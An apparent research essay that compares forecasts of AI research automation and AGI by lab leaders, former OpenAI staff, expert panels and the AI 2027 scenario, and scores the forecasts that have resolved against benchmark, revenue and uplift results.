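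That opinion suits his company, which has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest labs can spend on compute. If progress depends mainly on ideas, a small company has a better chance. His forecast also predates the change of mood over the winter of 2025–26. Better agents wouldn't necessarily change it, since an agent can become more reliable without learning as efficiently as a person.

Sutskever, Karpathy and Kokotajlo all left OpenAI in 2024, so by late 2025 their inside information was about equally old. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a median of about 2030 for AGI, Karpathy expected employee-like agents around 2035, and Sutskever gave a range from 2030 to 2045. All these dates were later than the March 2028 target that OpenAI had just announced. The information and incentive explanations both predict this, but all three were also forecasting something harder than a supervised AI researcher.

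Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder is a closer comparison. In January 2026 he forecast late 2029, about 20 months after OpenAI's target, even though his milestone is arguably easier. By April the difference was only about three months, although he hadn't gone back to work at OpenAI.

### Current leaders disagree too

In the passage Alberto quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he "reluctantly" reached his forecast of an AI-built successor by the end of 2028 after looking at "all the publicly available information". He can't easily set aside what he has seen at work, but if his public argument is sufficient, outsiders could reach the same conclusion without inside information.

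Dario Amodei, who runs the same company, had given an earlier date, 2026 or 2027, for a harder milestone. Amodei spoke 16 months before Clark, so the difference may reflect what happened in between rather than disagreement. It is also unclear how confident Anthropic was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but that the company sounds more confident in some statements than in others.

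By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Elon Musk went further and said, "We are in the Singularity."

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given the most cautious forecast for AGI among the lab leaders, roughly 2030 to 2035, and has said that reaching it may take one or two more breakthroughs. Others at Google have since said that AI is already helping to build its successors. In October 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*.

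Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He didn't give a date for automated research, and someone who had expected very fast progress could say the same and still have short timelines. But Meta is spending heavily on AI, and investors would presumably rather hear that agents are ahead of schedule, so leaders don't always sound optimistic even when they have a commercial reason to. However, a chief executive whose products are late also has a reason to say that the whole field is moving slowly.

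### Employer, role or research tradition

The comparison below uses each person's position at the time of the forecast.

| Person | Position | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Successor built without people | About 60% by end of 2028 |
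| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Supervised AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | All human cognitive abilities | About 2030 to 2035 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, as of April 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Formerly OpenAI | Employee-like agent | About 2035, as of October 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Formerly OpenAI | Learns as people do and becomes superhuman | About 2030 to 2045 |
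| Yann LeCun | Formerly Meta | Human-level intelligence | No date; language models aren't the path |

Where people work explains some of the pattern. The two Anthropic leaders gave early dates, while LeCun and Zuckerberg, both from Meta, sounded more sceptical. But the three people who left OpenAI in 2024 gave estimates that differ by years.

A person's role seems to matter less. Pachocki set a target less than three years away, while Sutskever, his predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, said five to 20 years. Part of that gap exists because they were describing different milestones. Chief executives' forecasts also range from Amodei's 2026 or 2027 to Hassabis's 2030 to 2035, although both men benefit when investors expect success.

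Research tradition best fits the disagreement among current and former staff. People who expect current methods to keep improving give earlier dates, and people who think something basic is missing from how models learn give later ones. But this explanation is partly circular, because their arguments about the methods determine which camp they belong to. It also doesn't easily explain why Sutskever began calling for new ideas after doing as much as almost anyone to make scaling successful, or why Karpathy changed his view of agents in two months with the same research training.

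People can also disagree without any of these differences. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-authored the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the scenario's other forecasters expected, partly because OpenAI might care more about selling products than about racing to AGI. Better data on OpenAI's models wouldn't settle that question, because it depends on what the company chooses to do.

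Journalists and podcast hosts chose these eight people because they are famous or have strong opinions, and sometimes because they had just changed their minds, so they aren't a representative sample of lab staff. If a lab has 3,000 employees and only 2% expect automated research to take more than 20 years, that is still 60 people, enough for a new sceptical interview every week for a year.

The most alarmed people are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones describes them as a small world in which Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. If several of them shorten their timelines in the same month, their forecasts shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

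## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check OpenAI's March 2028 target or LEAP's 2050 median yet, but lab staff and panellists have also made forecasts about 2025 and 2026. If lab staff expect automated research sooner because they understand AI better, their forecasts for those years should have been more accurate than other people's.

### What makes a score fair

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it was made before anyone knew the result and gives a date and an event precise enough to check. Someone other than the forecaster should judge the outcome, and the score has to include misses as well as hits.

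Precise forecasts are easier to score, as two examples in the review *2025 in AI predictions* show. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the reviewer marked the forecast false. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. The reviewer called this mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI is much better at some things than at others.

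Counting misses matters because so many people make predictions that some will be right by chance. If 64 people each flip a coin to predict six yes-or-no events, on average one of them will get all six right, and that person is the most likely to be interviewed.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten forecasts that the blog's author made in January. The author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes. By mid-August AI had clearly done two of the tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several others were close or debatable. The author estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

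But the author also judged the results, with help from two AI models that gave different answers on whether an AI had yet organised a child's birthday party. The author also admits choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### Panels have mostly expected too little on tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

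| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to get cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

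LEAP's experts made a similar mistake more recently. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

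The miss was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in the comments that when the institute asked the question, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems between them. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so they were off by about three. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem independently, it would get five or more right about one time in 20, and the best of several models would do so more often. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, but 15 problems are too few to show how badly the experts misjudged progress.

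In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

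The experts' 3.4 hours is almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give by the end of December:

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

With a doubling every four months, it would have been 6.4 hours, so the experts seem to have assumed something like the older, slower trend. Nearly all the progress they expected by December appeared within three weeks. In fact it had already happened, because METR had tested the model in March. Anyone at METR or Anthropic who knew the result could easily have forecast more accurately than the panel, but that advantage lasted only until May.

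Forecasters who expected faster progress did better. At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through its readers and followers on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, a view much closer to that of researchers at the labs than to that of most surveyed academics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

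| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
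| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two, and too high only on SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in that benchmark may partly explain the miss. OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so it would have been hard for a model to reach the forecast 88% by solving problems correctly.

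The largest miss was on revenue, which respondents underestimated even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI thinks that even from the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have produced no more than about $19 billion.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that after a year it might be writing "essentially all" of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code.

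The forecast failed for the software industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that it hadn't quite come true, despite wide use of coding tools.

The dispute is about Anthropic's own code. A month after the deadline, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at the company, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

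Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI was then writing about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, with the share reaching about 90% on only a minority of teams. Including single-use, throwaway scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90%, but people don't usually count those scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

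The blog Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favorable. Its author had set a reminder to laugh at Amodei's forecast a year later, but when he revisited it, he concluded that Amodei hadn't been exactly right and that his main error was oversimplifying.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after Amodei's forecast. If the share passed 90% that summer, Amodei was right about the direction, but reaching 90% took at least two and a half times as long as his upper limit of six months.

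One forecast is a poor basis for correcting another, but it can give a sense of scale. In January 2025, he forecast AI that beats almost everyone, with a later limit of the end of 2027, almost three years away. Stretching that wait by the same factor of two and a half moves the limit to 2032, still ten years before 2042, the 50% date for HLMI from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

Redwood's author was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the miss than by the miss itself, and now discounts his offhand claims but still trusts specific claims in Anthropic's system cards. The author had predicted that the forecast would fail, so is not a disinterested judge either.

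### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself the goal, about a year in advance, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that it had one, "according to our measurements". However, OpenAI chose the definition and the measurements, and judged the result itself.

The wording may also have become easier to satisfy. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI described a system that works "under human direction". The two descriptions may mean the same thing, since a human intern also takes direction, but an outside judge would have wanted to settle that in advance.

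The forecast would also have been easier to score if it had specified a success rate. OpenAI later reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Whether such a system "can carry out" tasks that take days depends on how often it has to succeed.

The test by Kirgis and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside examination. Its agents managed all the engineering, which suggests that an independent judge might well have agreed with OpenAI about well-defined tasks. The reviewers rejected both papers, but that doesn't count against the claim, because OpenAI never said its intern could choose a research direction well.

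OpenAI probably deserves some credit for this forecast, but nobody can say how much because no panel gave a probability for the same goal beforehand.

### How far behind *AI 2027* is reality?

*AI 2027* contains many more checkable predictions than any lab leader has made. The AI Futures Project scored its own first-year predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction with its result.

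They measured the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a development takes 18 months in reality and 12 in the scenario, the pace is 12/18, or 67%. In early 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace turns it into dates. The scenario was published in April 2025, and in it AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between about 21 and 32 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become 32 and 49 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to late 2028. The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so at 65% they preferred a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

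The results behind the single percentage are very uneven. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but the actual best score rose 2.5 points.

Because seven of their 15 individual predictions were about compute, the authors averaged within each category first to stop compute from dominating. This method gives 65%, while a plain average over all the predictions gives 75% and the median gives 84%.

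The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's measurements rose at only 66% of the pace in the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from their actual model. An outside judge might have insisted on using the published graph.

The prediction for 2026 will be harder to match. That central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Getting there from the 3.1 hours METR measured in March would take 5.3 doublings in nine months, or one every seven weeks. Even on the fast recent trend, the horizon doubles less than half as often.

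### How much one result should change a reader's mind

Jack Clark estimated about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A hypothetical panellist might give the same event a 10% chance.

- If it happens, Clark gave it six times the probability that the panellist did (60/10), so the result favours him 6 to 1.
- If it doesn't, the panellist gave that outcome 90% and Clark gave it 40%, so the result favours the panellist 2.25 to 1.

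The table shows how confident a reader would be that Clark has a better picture of AI than the panellist, after multiplying her starting odds by these ratios.

| Before the result | If it happens by end of 2028 | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% |

A reader who starts out 80% confident in Clark's forecast should still lean towards it if 2028 passes without the event, because Clark gave that outcome a 40% chance. A check at the end of 2027 would provide even weaker evidence. Clark gave the event about a 30% chance of happening by then. If the panellist gave it 3%, its absence would favour the panellist by only 1.4 to 1 (97/70).

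Redwood's author scores Amodei's code forecast in the same way. Amodei's range of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half, so the author reads him as giving the event roughly a 65% chance of happening within six months and a 35% chance of not happening by then. Because the forecast missed, someone who had put 75% on a miss would gain an advantage of 2.1 to 1 over him. The author claims "a little over 1 bit" of credit, which is a modest gain, since one bit is an advantage of 2 to 1.

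In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results are not independent, because language models improving faster than expected lies behind all four. If we count them as a single result of average size, they favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

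This method also works only when two people have forecast the same event. GPT-5.2's programming score counts against LEAP's median expert, but it isn't evidence that Amodei or Clark forecasts better, because neither published a forecast for that test.

### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the argument

Among AI Digest's respondents, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's dates for HLMI.

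Part of the explanation is that people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores imply for timelines. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ mainly in how far they trust benchmark progress as a sign of progress towards HLMI, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and their timelines could still differ by decades.

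AI can do well on a research benchmark and still be far from able to do a researcher's job. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench (a score of 1), but the labs still needed their researchers. The benchmark's seven tasks give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments running at once.

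The same objection applies to time horizons. Naam says forecasters have been very accurate in many cases, but if he is right that AI does much worse on real research tasks, *AI 2027*'s 104% grade for time horizons measures progress on tidy tasks, and *AI 2027* would have scored much worse on work like a lab's own. Revenue is evidence against this objection, because customers were paying the labs almost twice what even optimistic forecasters expected, which is hard to explain if AI were improving only at tests.

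In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero. The long-run questions were about catastrophes rather than research automation, but the result is another reason for caution, because skill at one kind of forecast may be a poor guide to another.

Uplift is a closer measure of research automation than any of these tests, but it is the hardest to score. Redwood's author thought that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that four times as productive seemed more likely if the engineers were maintaining the quality of the code they merged.

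The same problem arose in grading *AI 2027*. The scenario projected that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its uplift forecast at only 17%. One author explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of where uplift started, rather than how fast it was rising. The project also told a reader that it had published the scenario before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and that its figure for early 2025 had been too high.

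By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecast hadn't changed since April 2025, but within a year the estimated effect had gone from far behind it to ahead of it, partly because research had sped up and partly because nobody had been able to measure uplift well.
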